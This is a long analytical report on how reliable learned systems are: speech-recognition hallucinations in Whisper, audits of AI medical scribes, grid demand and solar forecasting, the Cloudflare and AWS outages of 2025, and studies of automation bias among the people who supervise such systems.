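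Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of clips from the control group. Among speakers with similar ages, education and other characteristics, the figures were 1.8 and 1.1 per cent.

According to the team, Whisper invents text more often for people with aphasia because they pause more, which leaves more stretches without speech. On average, 41 per cent of their audio contained no voice, compared with 15 per cent for the control group. This probably explains part of the difference, since a gap in silence of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28 per cent in the team's statistical model. But within each group, the clips with invented text had hardly more silence than the others, for example 42.4 against 40.6 per cent among speakers with aphasia.

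Ordinary errors affect speakers with aphasia far more often than invented text does. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Kollapally and Akers in which the best of four recognisers had a median word error rate of about 21 per cent on aphasic speech. Verbs were under-represented in the transcripts from all four.

### Newer versions and rivals

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips again, and only 12 still produced invented text. In the spring, the same clips had produced invented text in 312 of 374 runs, so the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The team thinks it came from an OpenAI update in late November.

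Retesting clips that had failed before could not show whether the recogniser now failed on others, so the team also tested 250 other clips and found one new case of invented text. From this result, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2 per cent. The overall rate may have fallen, but the sample is too small to show it.

The team sent the 187 clips to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The test was biased against Whisper, because the team had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed. A rival that invented text just as often, but on other clips, would have failed on only about two of the 187. One clean result is therefore weak evidence that a rival invents text less often than Whisper, but five are stronger evidence, since five such rivals would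 have produced about nine failures between them.

Other companies' recognisers now have the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR on noise recordings that should yield an empty transcript, and they produced text for 25 to 29 per cent of the files. The test set comes from the developers of a competing model, which produced text for 4.5 per cent. These rates can't be compared with the 1 per cent in *Careless Whisper*, because nearly every clip in that study contained speech.

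Larger versions of Whisper aren't consistently better. When Aparin and colleagues tested Whisper on a collection of city noises, the small version produced text for 67 per cent of clips and large-v3 for 95 per cent. On another collection, of everyday sounds, large-v3 did slightly better than the small version. Ginjala and colleagues tested Whisper on 511 clips of Indian-accented English. The medium version inserted 1.5 extra words for every 100 spoken, and large-v3 inserted 9.6. Most of these were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but about 9 per cent were made-up content that changed the meaning.

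In its model card for Whisper, a document that describes the model and its intended uses, OpenAI recommends against using it in high-risk settings such as decision-making. That is reasonable advice for a company building a product, but a patient whose doctor uses the product is unlikely to see it. Updates also have limited reach, because OpenAI can replace the model behind its own service but not the copies other people have downloaded. According to Zolkepli, people download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone.

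Companies have disclosed less about unequal error rates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with companies' disclosures. It classifies the racial gap found in 2020 as a risk that none of the five providers disclosed before or after the audit.

### One per cent of 10,000 clips

If a service transcribed 10,000 clips a day and 1 per cent of the transcripts contained invented text, 100 transcripts would be affected daily. About 38 of those would contain explicit harms if the share in *Careless Whisper* applied.

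The risk is also higher for a whole document than for a clip. A 20-minute appointment contains 120 clips of ten seconds. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70

or 70 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, because inventions may cluster in a few bad recordings and many services process longer stretches of audio at once. But a buyer should ask for the rate per finished document, not just per clip.

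When a service keeps the audio, staff can listen to a doubtful passage or transcribe it again to see whether the words change. After deletion, if 100 of a day's 10,000 transcripts contain invented text, nobody can tell which ones. The operator can't even estimate how many there are, because a random check also needs the audio. Deletion does protect speakers' privacy, so one compromise would be to keep a small random sample of recordings for a few weeks, with the speakers' consent, and have people check the transcripts against them before deletion.

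### Medical notes

Doctors increasingly use *AI scribes*, products that record an appointment and draft the medical note. A speech recogniser produces a transcript, and a language model then turns it into a note. An error in the note can come from either stage.

Some clinical errors begin with the recogniser. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, cites tests in which Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90 per cent of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. If a nurse asks about chest pain and the patient answers "uh-uh", the transcript may contain the question without the answer. Many audits would not count this as an error. The 2020 audit, for instance, removed "mhm" and similar sounds before scoring because the services handled them differently,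 which made the comparison fairer but hid errors that matter in a clinic.

The most prominent recent audit covers the finished notes. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. Staff from Ontario Health and the provincial health ministry did the testing, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). Each scribe processed two simulated appointments. All 20 made at least one error. The press report *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* gives the totals:

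| Problem in at least one test | Scribes, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details | 17 |
| Recorded information incorrectly | 12 |
| Invented information about the patient | 9 |

According to CP24 (2026), most of the scribes named a different drug from the one prescribed, and some added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. The totals do not separate recognition errors from language model errors. A wrong drug name could easily be a recognition error, but an invented referral seems more likely to come from the language model, which has learned what medical notes usually contain.

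Auditors could separate the recogniser's errors from the language model's by also giving the language model a correct transcript written by a person. If the note still included a referral that was not in the transcript, the recogniser could not have caused the error. Clinics need to know the source because the remedies differ. A better microphone might help with a wrongly transcribed drug name, but it would not stop a language model from adding a blood test.

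The Ontario result is good evidence that errors are common across products, but two appointments are too few to estimate any one product's error rate. A scribe that invented something in a quarter of its notes would have a 56 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75) of inventing nothing in either test. The 11 scribes that invented nothing may therefore be no safer than the other nine.

Critics also say the results are out of date. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), says the evaluation took place several years ago and newer systems are better. The C.D. Howe Institute, however, says the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Newer versions may well be better, but this needs to be tested. CP24 also reports that the ministry gave the accuracy of the notes a fairly low weight when it chose suppliers, a problem a newer model would not fix.

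More than 5,000 doctors take part in the programme, with no reported cases of patient harm, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. This is only mildly reassuring, because a doctor who later relied on a wrong note might never discover where the mistake came from. The tools also have benefits. One geriatrician told JMIR, a medical journal, that his scribe lets him look at patients instead of his laptop and gets him home 30 minutes earlier.

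### Social work, courts and emergency calls

The charity CARE (2026), citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities in Britain use AI transcription in social care. For this research, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland during 2025, according to the social care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). CARE also reports false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records.

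Unlike laboratory tests, interviews can show that such errors reach real files, but not how often, since social workers can report only the errors they noticed. The institute's Imogen Parker (2026) also sees large potential benefits, arguing in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care, provided that someone reviews the output properly.

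Even when a transcript is perfect, its summary can contain errors that an audit of the speech recogniser would not find. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, describes the school's research on language models that generate and summarise case notes. The models used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often in descriptions of men, and more often left out similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. The researchers, led by Sam Rickman, do not know which models councils use, so they have identified a risk to test for rather than measured a fault in a particular council's records.

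Results from clinics and social work should not be applied directly to courts or emergency calls. Emergency callers speak over a telephone line, and they are often frightened, with other people talking nearby. Answers on these calls and in court are often short. In *Decoding disparities*, Amazon's general service had an error rate of 86 per cent on utterances of fewer than five words, compared with 37 per cent on those of more than 11, mostly because it attributed words to the wrong speaker. A court transcript with that kind of error could show a lawyer's suggestion as the witness's words.

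An invented sentence could do even more damage in criminal cases. In one clip from *Careless Whisper*, a speaker described a boy with an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. Koenecke and colleagues warn that invented text in the transcript of a trial or a prison phone call could influence a decision about a defendant.

### Sample size and repeat tests

A court or ambulance service that tests a recogniser on its own recordings must also decide how many it needs. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that auditors report at least the numbers of speakers and utterances, the minutes of audio, the devices and the recording conditions. It allows small samples for a pilot but recommends larger ones, with margins of error, before anyone makes claims about a service in use.

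Auditors need large samples to measure rare errors. If a recogniser produces no invented text in 300 independent clips, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing with the usual 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 independent clips with no invented text. The same number of clips from only a few speakers would be weaker evidence, because a person's accent or pauses affect all of their clips.

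The result also applies only to the version tested. A customer can rerun the same recordings after each update, which takes little work once people have transcribed them. Keeping some of the recordings private is safer, because a company could train on a published test set, even by accident, and its next version would then score well on those clips without transcribing other calls any better.

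## Operating records and failure reports from grids and networks

People must transcribe recordings before they can audit a speech recogniser. A grid operator can check a demand forecast with much less work, because its meters show the actual demand within hours. The operator's records can cover every hour of the year, including unusual days that a test set might leave out. The public accounts of two machine-learning forecasts, from Britain and Québec, are much less detailed, since one gives a percentage and the other describes a single day.

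### A solar forecast that improved by 33 per cent

Britain's grid operator, NESO, says that a solar forecast it worked on with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science, is 33 per cent more accurate than the old method. The old method used a very simple formula to estimate each region's output from the capacity of its installed panels and the strength of the sunlight, then added up the regions. Such a formula might give 500 MW for 1,000 MW of panels at half of full sunlight.

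The new method began with a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the weather data, such as whether sunlight exceeds a certain level and then whether temperature does. It then gives an output figure based on past hours with the same test results. The tests are chosen during training, and the forecast is the average over hundreds of trees. This forest used about 80 inputs, including temperature and much more detailed sunlight data. The operator then combined it with several other learned models, and the 33 per cent figure is for the whole combination.

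The operator therefore changed the inputs and the method at the same time. Solar panels produce less when they are hot, so an engineer could have added temperature and the finer sunlight data to the old formula. NESO does not compare the new forecast with such a formula, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from machine learning.

The percentage is also ambiguous, because NESO names neither the error measure nor the test period. If the average error was 300 MW before, the figure most naturally means that it fell to about 200 MW. But it could also mean that the old error was 33 per cent larger than the new one, which would then be about 226 MW.

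One advantage of the old formula is that it is easy to update when capacity grows. An ordinary random forest averages outputs from its training data, so it cannot forecast more than the highest output in those data. If new panels raised the country's capacity by a fifth, the forest's forecasts for the sunniest days would be too low until engineers retrained it, while the old formula would need only a new capacity figure. Developers can avoid the problem by training the forest to predict output as a share of capacity and then multiplying by capacity, as the old formula does.

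### Hydro-Québec's hot day in May

Hydro-Québec is the main electricity supplier in the Canadian province of Québec. Thomas's *Redefining load forecasting and management* traces the utility's learned demand forecasts to a 2018 experiment with a simple neural network for one substation. After five years of research, the utility put deep neural networks into production in October 2023. They forecast demand in detail for the next 36 hours and hour by hour for 10 to 12 days, and can forecast up to 42 days ahead by assuming normal weather for the season.

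The neural networks are now the main model, but two older models still run alongside them, and staff can step in when the forecasts differ widely. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the older of those two models predicted that demand would fall as usual. Demand did not fall, and an operator had to correct the forecast by 1,500 MW. The neural network had correctly predicted that the usual drop would not happen.

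LF Energy's (2024) summary of a talk by Hydro-Québec's Stéphane Dellacherie may help explain how such a large error can arise. In cold weather, the province's demand falls as the temperature rises, because people need less heating, but in hot weather it rises with the temperature because people use air conditioning. A one-degree change in Montréal can change demand by 100 MW.

A model might fit cool spring days well by subtracting 100 MW for each extra degree. Between 15 and 30 degrees it would predict a drop of 1,500 MW, while real demand might fall and then rise back to its starting level. Such a model could be good on ordinary days and very wrong on a hot one, though this is not necessarily what went wrong on 22 May.

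The older models also learned from data. *Enlsip.jl* (Borie, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the utility's established demand models, which has between 258 and 726 parameters, depending on the configuration. A program fits them, subject to hundreds of constraints, by minimising the sum of the squared errors, the same objective as in the one-number queue predictor. The paper does not connect this model with the miss on 22 May. If the model that missed was of the same type, that day's results compare a hand-written formula with fitted parameters to a much more flexible fitted model, rather than rules to learning.

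One day is weak evidence, particularly when it was chosen because the older model failed. If two equally good models make unrelated errors, the second will almost certainly do better on the first one's worst day of the year, and its developer could tell the same story. Thomas also doesn't report how far the neural network's forecast was from the actual demand that day.

Other accounts by the utility's staff are favourable but contain few numbers. *Adoption of AI for power systems at Hydro-Québec* (Nadeau, 2025) describes learned demand forecasting as mature enough for everyday operations. Hydro-Québec's *Annual Review 2024*, which covers its research centre, mentions the forecasts briefly and gives no error figures. According to LF Energy's account of Dellacherie's talk, the system predicted spikes in demand when temperatures fell to −40°C, and deep learning reduced human intervention in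 forecasting by 95 per cent.

The 95 per cent reduction in corrections would save staff a lot of work. A team that used to correct 200 forecasts a year, for example, would now correct 10. But the figure measures how often staff stepped in, not how accurate the forecasts were. Staff might step in less because the forecasts have improved, or because they have come to trust the forecasts more, in which case they would also miss some errors.

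Sylvain Clermont, the lead author of a United Nations case study on the utility's use of AI, told Thomas that both kinds of model are fairly accurate on a typical day, but that the older ones do badly on a growing number of days, when the gap reaches hundreds of megawatts. If he is right, a yearly average would understate the benefit, since most of it comes on a few days. Innovations of the World's *Hydro Québec*, a promotional profile, adds that the older models have many manually adjusted parameters, which makes them hard to keep up to date as people work from home or buy electric cars.

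Hydro-Québec could settle much of this by publishing the errors of all its models for every day since October 2023. The models forecast the same demand on the same days, so comparing them would avoid the main difficulty of a road trial, which is that only one controller can run at a time.

### A lockdown is not a heatwave

The pandemic caused a more severe distribution shift. Clermont recalls that people stayed at home, industries stopped and demand changed overnight, and that operators had no similar earlier event to fit a model to. He gives no figures for the errors, but a simple model shows what determines how long they last.

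Suppose demand drops by 2,000 MW on the first day of a lockdown and stays at that lower level. The model forecasts the average of its training days, and engineers retrain it every night on the most recent ones. The two longer periods in the table come from Borie and colleagues, whose calibrations use 4,392 to 17,568 data points. If each point covers one hour, that is 183 to 732 days.

| Training period | Error on the first day | Error after 30 days |
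|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2,000 MW | 0 |
| 183 days | 2,000 MW | about 1,670 MW |
| 732 days | 2,000 MW | about 1,920 MW |

A month of lockdown makes up only 4 per cent of two years of training data, so it hardly changes the forecast. A model trained on only the most recent 30 days adapts to the lockdown, but by July it has no data on winter. When the lockdown ends, the model that adapted fastest will forecast too little demand until it adapts back.

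Real models are less crude than the one in this example. An engineer can add yesterday's error to today's forecast, which here would remove the whole error on the second day. But this correction would also carry the effect of a one-time event, such as a factory closing for a holiday, into the next day's forecast.

Hydro-Québec did not put its neural networks into production until 2023, so they were not in daily use during the first lockdowns. The success on 22 May is weak evidence of how they would have performed then. Hot days are unusual in May, but the training data presumably included hot summer days, from which a flexible model could learn the effect of air conditioning. In March 2020, the utility's records contained no lockdowns from which a model could learn.

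In LF Energy's summary, engineers train new models, try them out in real time and collect feedback from the operating teams. How quickly the forecasts recover from a shock therefore depends on how fast those people work, as well as on the network. Thomas writes instead that AI "continuously learns and adapts its predictions", which suggests that it would catch up by itself.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

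Cloudflare (2025) described an outage on the day it happened. The outage involved a learned model but, unlike a missed forecast, was not caused by a fault in what the model had learned. Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its bot detection product uses a learned model to score every request for whether a program or a person sent it, and customers can use the scores to block bots.

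The model judges each request by a set of traits, or *features*, and a file lists which ones. Bots change their tactics quickly, so the company rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. On 18 November the following happened:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see the details of some underlying tables.
2. The query that builds the feature file asked for the columns of a certain table but did not specify the database. It now returned the same columns a second time, from the underlying tables.
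3. The file grew to more than 200 features. The software that handles web traffic had a limit of 200, because it sets aside memory for them in advance.
4. The code noticed that the file was over the limit and produced an error. Nothing in the program dealt with that error, so the program crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to customers' websites got an error page.

Cloudflare's figures do not quite add up. It says the model normally uses about 60 features and that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120. The database query may have added more than one extra copy of each row, or the ordinary file may have held more rows than the model used.

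The fault was hard to recognise because it came and went. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so each five-minute run produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database handled it. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again. The company's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, also went down by coincidence. Staff suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored most traffic. The remaining services were back at 17:06.

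Measurements by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) fit this account. From about 11:30, the company recorded server errors rather than lost connections at many services that depend on Cloudflare. These measurements independently confirm the timing and symptoms, but Cloudflare is the only source for the faulty query.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked bots would therefore have turned away large numbers of human visitors. Cloudflare considered this less harmful than the crash, and during the incident its staff moved two services back to the older version. The failure was also harder to notice, because sites that did not use the scores loaded normally and blocked visitors were not told that the score was wrong.

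Cloudflare first restored an earlier file and restarted the software. It then promised four changes, none of which involved retraining the bot detector: checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, adding more switches for turning features off across the network, stopping error reports from overloading its machines, and reviewing how each module handles errors.

A short check would probably have prevented the outage. It could have rejected any file that had more than 200 features or whose length had changed by more than a fifth, and kept the previous file. Bot detection would have become slightly out of date, as it did with the eventual repair.

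The learned component did matter in one respect, because it needs fresh data to keep up with bots. To supply that data, Cloudflare had built a channel that could change every machine within minutes, and the same channel distributed the bad file.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a longer failure and mentions no learned component. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and DynamoDB is a database that many of its other services rely on. A program reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer.

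Hand-written automation keeps those addresses up to date. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute requests among machines, and regularly writes a new plan for which load balancers to use and how much traffic to send to each. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the system can keep working if one or two copies fail.

The failure was a *race*, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a certain order. With invented plan numbers, it went like this:

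1. Enactor A takes plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts to apply it. Unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans. Enactor B takes plan 140, quickly applies it to every address, and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It made its check only once, at the start, and the result is now out of date.
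4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 for being 40 versions old. Because plan 100 is now in use, every address for the service disappears, and the system is left in a state in which no Enactor can apply a new plan.

Each step makes sense if the others are not happening at the same time. The addresses vanished at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers found the source 50 minutes later and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

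The disruption nevertheless lasted until 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours, and more than four-fifths of that time came after the original fault was repaired. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds leases on them, which are claims to control them that it must renew regularly. It lost many of these leases while the database was unreachable. When it tried to renew them all at once, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted machines until the queue cleared.

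A safety mechanism then made the problem worse. AWS regularly tests its load balancers and takes unhealthy ones out of service. New machines were starting before their network settings had arrived, so they failed the tests although nothing was wrong with them. The system repeatedly removed these machines and put them back when they passed the next test. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by switching off automatic removal.

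The customer support site had a similar weakness. It was designed to skip the account check if the account system failed to respond. That night the account system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. Engineers who build safeguards around a learned component face the same problem, because a trained network nearly always returns an answer, and the danger is that the answer is wrong.

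All the changes AWS made or announced were to hand-written control. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, a test of the server system's recovery procedure, and a way of slowing incoming work when queues are long.

Although the code was readable, the defect behind this failure went unnoticed until an unlikely sequence of delays exposed it. Engineers could afterward reconstruct the sequence and identify the check that had become out of date.

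### Three places for a fault

The cases differ in where the fault lay, and so in what would repair it.

| Where the fault lies | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Learned or fitted behaviour | Hydro-Québec's older model predicts a drop in demand that does not come | correct the forecast by hand, then refit or replace the model |
| Data that feed the model | duplicate rows in Cloudflare's feature file | restore good data and check new data before use |
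| Surrounding code | Cloudflare's unhandled error; AWS's out-of-date check | change the code |

An investigator can locate a fault by asking whether the failure would still have happened if one part had worked perfectly. A perfect bot detector would not have prevented the Cloudflare outage, because the software crashed while loading the file. Either a correct file or code that handled an oversized file properly would have prevented it, so the outage had one cause in the data and another in the code. Calling it an AI failure because it involved a learned model would assign the repair to the wrong team.

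The test is harder to apply to Hydro-Québec. If the weather forecast for 22 May was wrong, the fault lay partly in the data, and a better demand model would not have fixed that part. But the neural network succeeded on the same day, which suggests that the weather forecast was good enough, provided both models used the same one.

Faults in learned behaviour are also the hardest of the three to notice. Cloudflare's automated test detected the crash within about three minutes, but a forecast that is 1,500 MW too low sets off no such alarm. Staff may notice it only when a second model gives a different forecast or when they see the actual demand.

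### What the public record leaves out

No learned controller is confirmed to have caused a blackout, road crash or network outage in these cases. The model that missed the heat only made a forecast, which a person corrected. Cloudflare's bot detector did not select its own feature file, and Amazon's automation was hand-written.

The published failure reports are far too few to show that a learned component has never caused a serious failure, and few learned components control anything directly. If 20 learned controllers had each run for two years, and each caused a serious failure once a century on average, the expected number of failures would be 0.4 and the chance of seeing none would be 67 per cent. A record with no failures would therefore be likely even if the hand-written controllers they replaced were several times safer.

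Failure reports explain how a failure happened, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many similar systems ran without trouble, and for how long. Two large outages in the autumn of 2025 therefore cannot show whether hand-written automation is more or less reliable than learned components.

Companies also choose much of what becomes public. The AWS list of public post-event summaries has seven entries for 2019 to 2025. A company of that size presumably has many smaller faults. If a learned component contributed to some of them, outsiders would probably not find out unless the law required a report.

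On a grid, ordinary operations can hide a learned model's mistakes. Operators hold reserve against forecast errors, so a bad forecast usually raises balancing costs rather than causing a blackout. Staff also catch some errors before they affect the grid. The 1,500 MW correction in Québec became public because the utility chose to include it in a review of its AI models, where it made the new model look good. There may be unreported days when the neural network was wrong and an older model was right.

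Police reports of road crashes could omit the role of a learned policy. Suppose the policy leaves a speed sign at 70 mph just before a queue and a driver runs into the last car. The report would probably record, correctly, that the driver was going too fast or following too closely. To find out whether the sign contributed, an investigator would need the sensor readings, the policy's choice, any change a guard made, and the version of the policy in use at the time.

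Even with those records, the investigator would have to find out whether the earlier rule would have shown a lower limit. Operators can check by running the old rule on the saved sensor readings, as the team on Interstate 24 did when it tested the warnings. This takes little work if the operator has kept both the readings and a working copy of the old software.

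## Studies of the people who supervise learned systems

People can supervise a learned component by setting safeguards in advance, by approving each output before it takes effect, by watching it run and stepping in when needed, or by reviewing its actions afterwards. Staff at a road agency do the last of these when they rerun an old rule on saved sensor readings to check a learned policy. The speed of the task largely determines which of these methods people can use.

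### Four forms of oversight

| Form | Example | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | a doctor signs a drafted note | with many outputs, people approve out of habit |
| Watching and intervening | control-room staff correct a forecast | attention fades when little happens |
| Setting guards in advance | I-24 software removes illegal speed limits | a guard covers only what somebody foresaw |
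| Checking records afterwards | an agency compares crash counts | the harm has already happened |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common terms for these arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, and a person "on the loop" watches for exceptions. A person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which roughly covers the last two rows. The work recommends combining these forms according to the stakes, for instance by requiring individual approval only above a certain value or when a decision affects vulnerable people.

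On Interstate 24 near Nashville, staff cannot approve each of the software's decisions individually. The software updates 67 signs every 30 seconds, which makes 192,960 decisions a day. A person who spent five seconds on each would need 268 hours to review one day's decisions. Staff therefore have to rely on safeguards, on watching the road and on later analysis.

Boston's engineers have far more time to review the timing changes that Google's Green Light suggests. According to the City of Boston, they assess each suggestion for safety, feasibility and effectiveness before using it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* explains that most suggestions are small, such as moving a few seconds of green from one direction to another. Even at an hour each, one engineer could review the 114 junctions in the city's announcement in less than three working weeks.

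The engineers also have information that Google lacks. Green Light infers a junction's current signal sequence from the movement of phones, and engineers can spot errors because they have the city's actual plan. They can also compare Google's traffic data with the city's own road sensors, as Boston's chief innovation officer told Axios in *Boston's partnership with Google is its latest AI experiment* (2024). By the launch, Google had analysed hundreds of junctions over five months and the city had used four suggestions, according to Transportation Today's *Boston, Google partner on AI-based traffic signal optimization*. This suggests that engineers did not accept every suggestion, although some may only have been waiting for review.

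Grid operators often have minutes to decide, which is enough time to choose between a few prepared options. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, uses a tool called GridOptions that offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision tools in a grid control room and says that operators keep full control. According to *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, operators can reject a plan but cannot work with the tool to refine it.

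### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why having a person watch an automatic system and intervene when needed often fails to combine the machine's speed with the person's judgement. She was writing mainly about industrial plants that ran automatically until something went wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate, so operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out, including the rare emergencies.

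Handling emergencies requires skills that operators lose without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also forget how the plant behaves when they don't use that knowledge. Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants benefited from the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

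An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to respond to a sudden failure has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

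Bainbridge's most serious point is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that the decisions are right. She calls this "an impossible task". The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Learned policies make checking harder because there is no written rule that an engineer could later compare with the decision.

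In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely practise. Her suggestions included a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

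Part of this argument applies less well to learned components. Nobody in Nashville needs to practise setting 67 speed signs by hand, because the earlier hand-written rule could take over from a faulty policy. Forecasting is closer to the plants Bainbridge described. Staff at Hydro-Québec reportedly correct far fewer demand forecasts than before, so recruits will have few chances to learn when and how to make a correction.

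### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a bad plan for rerouting power. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If traffic operators can accept a signal plan with one click but must write a report to reject it, they will probably let some bad plans through simply because rejecting them takes more effort.

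Labelling data is very different from running a control room, however, and the results seem to depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. In five of the nine, the participants were online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies tested experts on something like their real work and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias used experts on suitable tasks. The survey's subtotals for the nine studies add up to ten, so it probably counted one study twice.

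The survey attributes this to many participants having no reason to check the advice carefully. That is plausible, and a good reason not to apply percentages from online experiments to engineers. For example, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* recruited 150 members of the public to judge defendants using wrong AI assessments, although the experiment was modelled on a Spanish prison-service system. But experts in a study also know that researchers are watching them, and they may check less carefully in their normal work.

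Research on *complacency*, meaning too little monitoring of a system that usually works, supports Bainbridge's argument more directly. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people noticed more of the machine's failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

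A more reliable component can improve safety less than its developers expect, because the staff who supervise it may become less watchful. Suppose one controller makes 20 serious mistakes a year and staff catch 80 per cent of them, which leaves 4. A better controller makes only 5, but staff now catch only 40 per cent, which leaves 3. Serious mistakes have fallen by 75 per cent, but uncaught ones by only 25 per cent.

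The psychological mechanism is less clear. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a more reliable system. It found about the same amount of mind wandering at different levels of reliability, but it had only 16 participants, volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the result is correct, an occasional failure will not keep a bored supervisor attentive.

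Railway signallers are perhaps the closest well-studied group to traffic controllers. *Understanding Is Key* reports on observations of signallers using real automation under normal conditions and on questionnaires they completed. Signallers who understood the automation better intervened less and more often left it to run unmonitored. How much they intervened was more closely related to their understanding than to their opinions of how reliable or competent the automation was.

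This could mean that knowledgeable signallers step in only when it helps, or that their knowledge has made them complacent. Observing them under normal conditions cannot show which is true, because the difference would appear only when the automation failed.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in a replica power grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The room has 16 operator consoles and a wall of 40 screens. Experienced operators use a learned recommender while working out what would happen if part of the grid failed. Because of pandemic restrictions, the team studied operators one at a time, without colleagues who might question their decisions.

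A European project, AI4REALNET, covers railways as well as power grids. It has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to the EU's research portal CORDIS, and its protocols measure operators' trust and workload. The most useful measure of whether human oversight works would be the share of bad suggestions that operators reject. Researchers would also need to report the share of good suggestions that operators reject, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

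### Checking automatic transcripts

Doctors who use AI scribes provide much more evidence about checking, because they are supposed to read and correct each draft before signing it. The review *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. If these figures are shares of notes, about one note in 13 still contained such an error after review.

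Doctors at a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their AI scribe made some errors that were easy to spot, such as turning the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. A draft that advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy is more dangerous, because the patient had described a history of cancer and the advice fitted the conversation, although a cardiologist would not normally give it.

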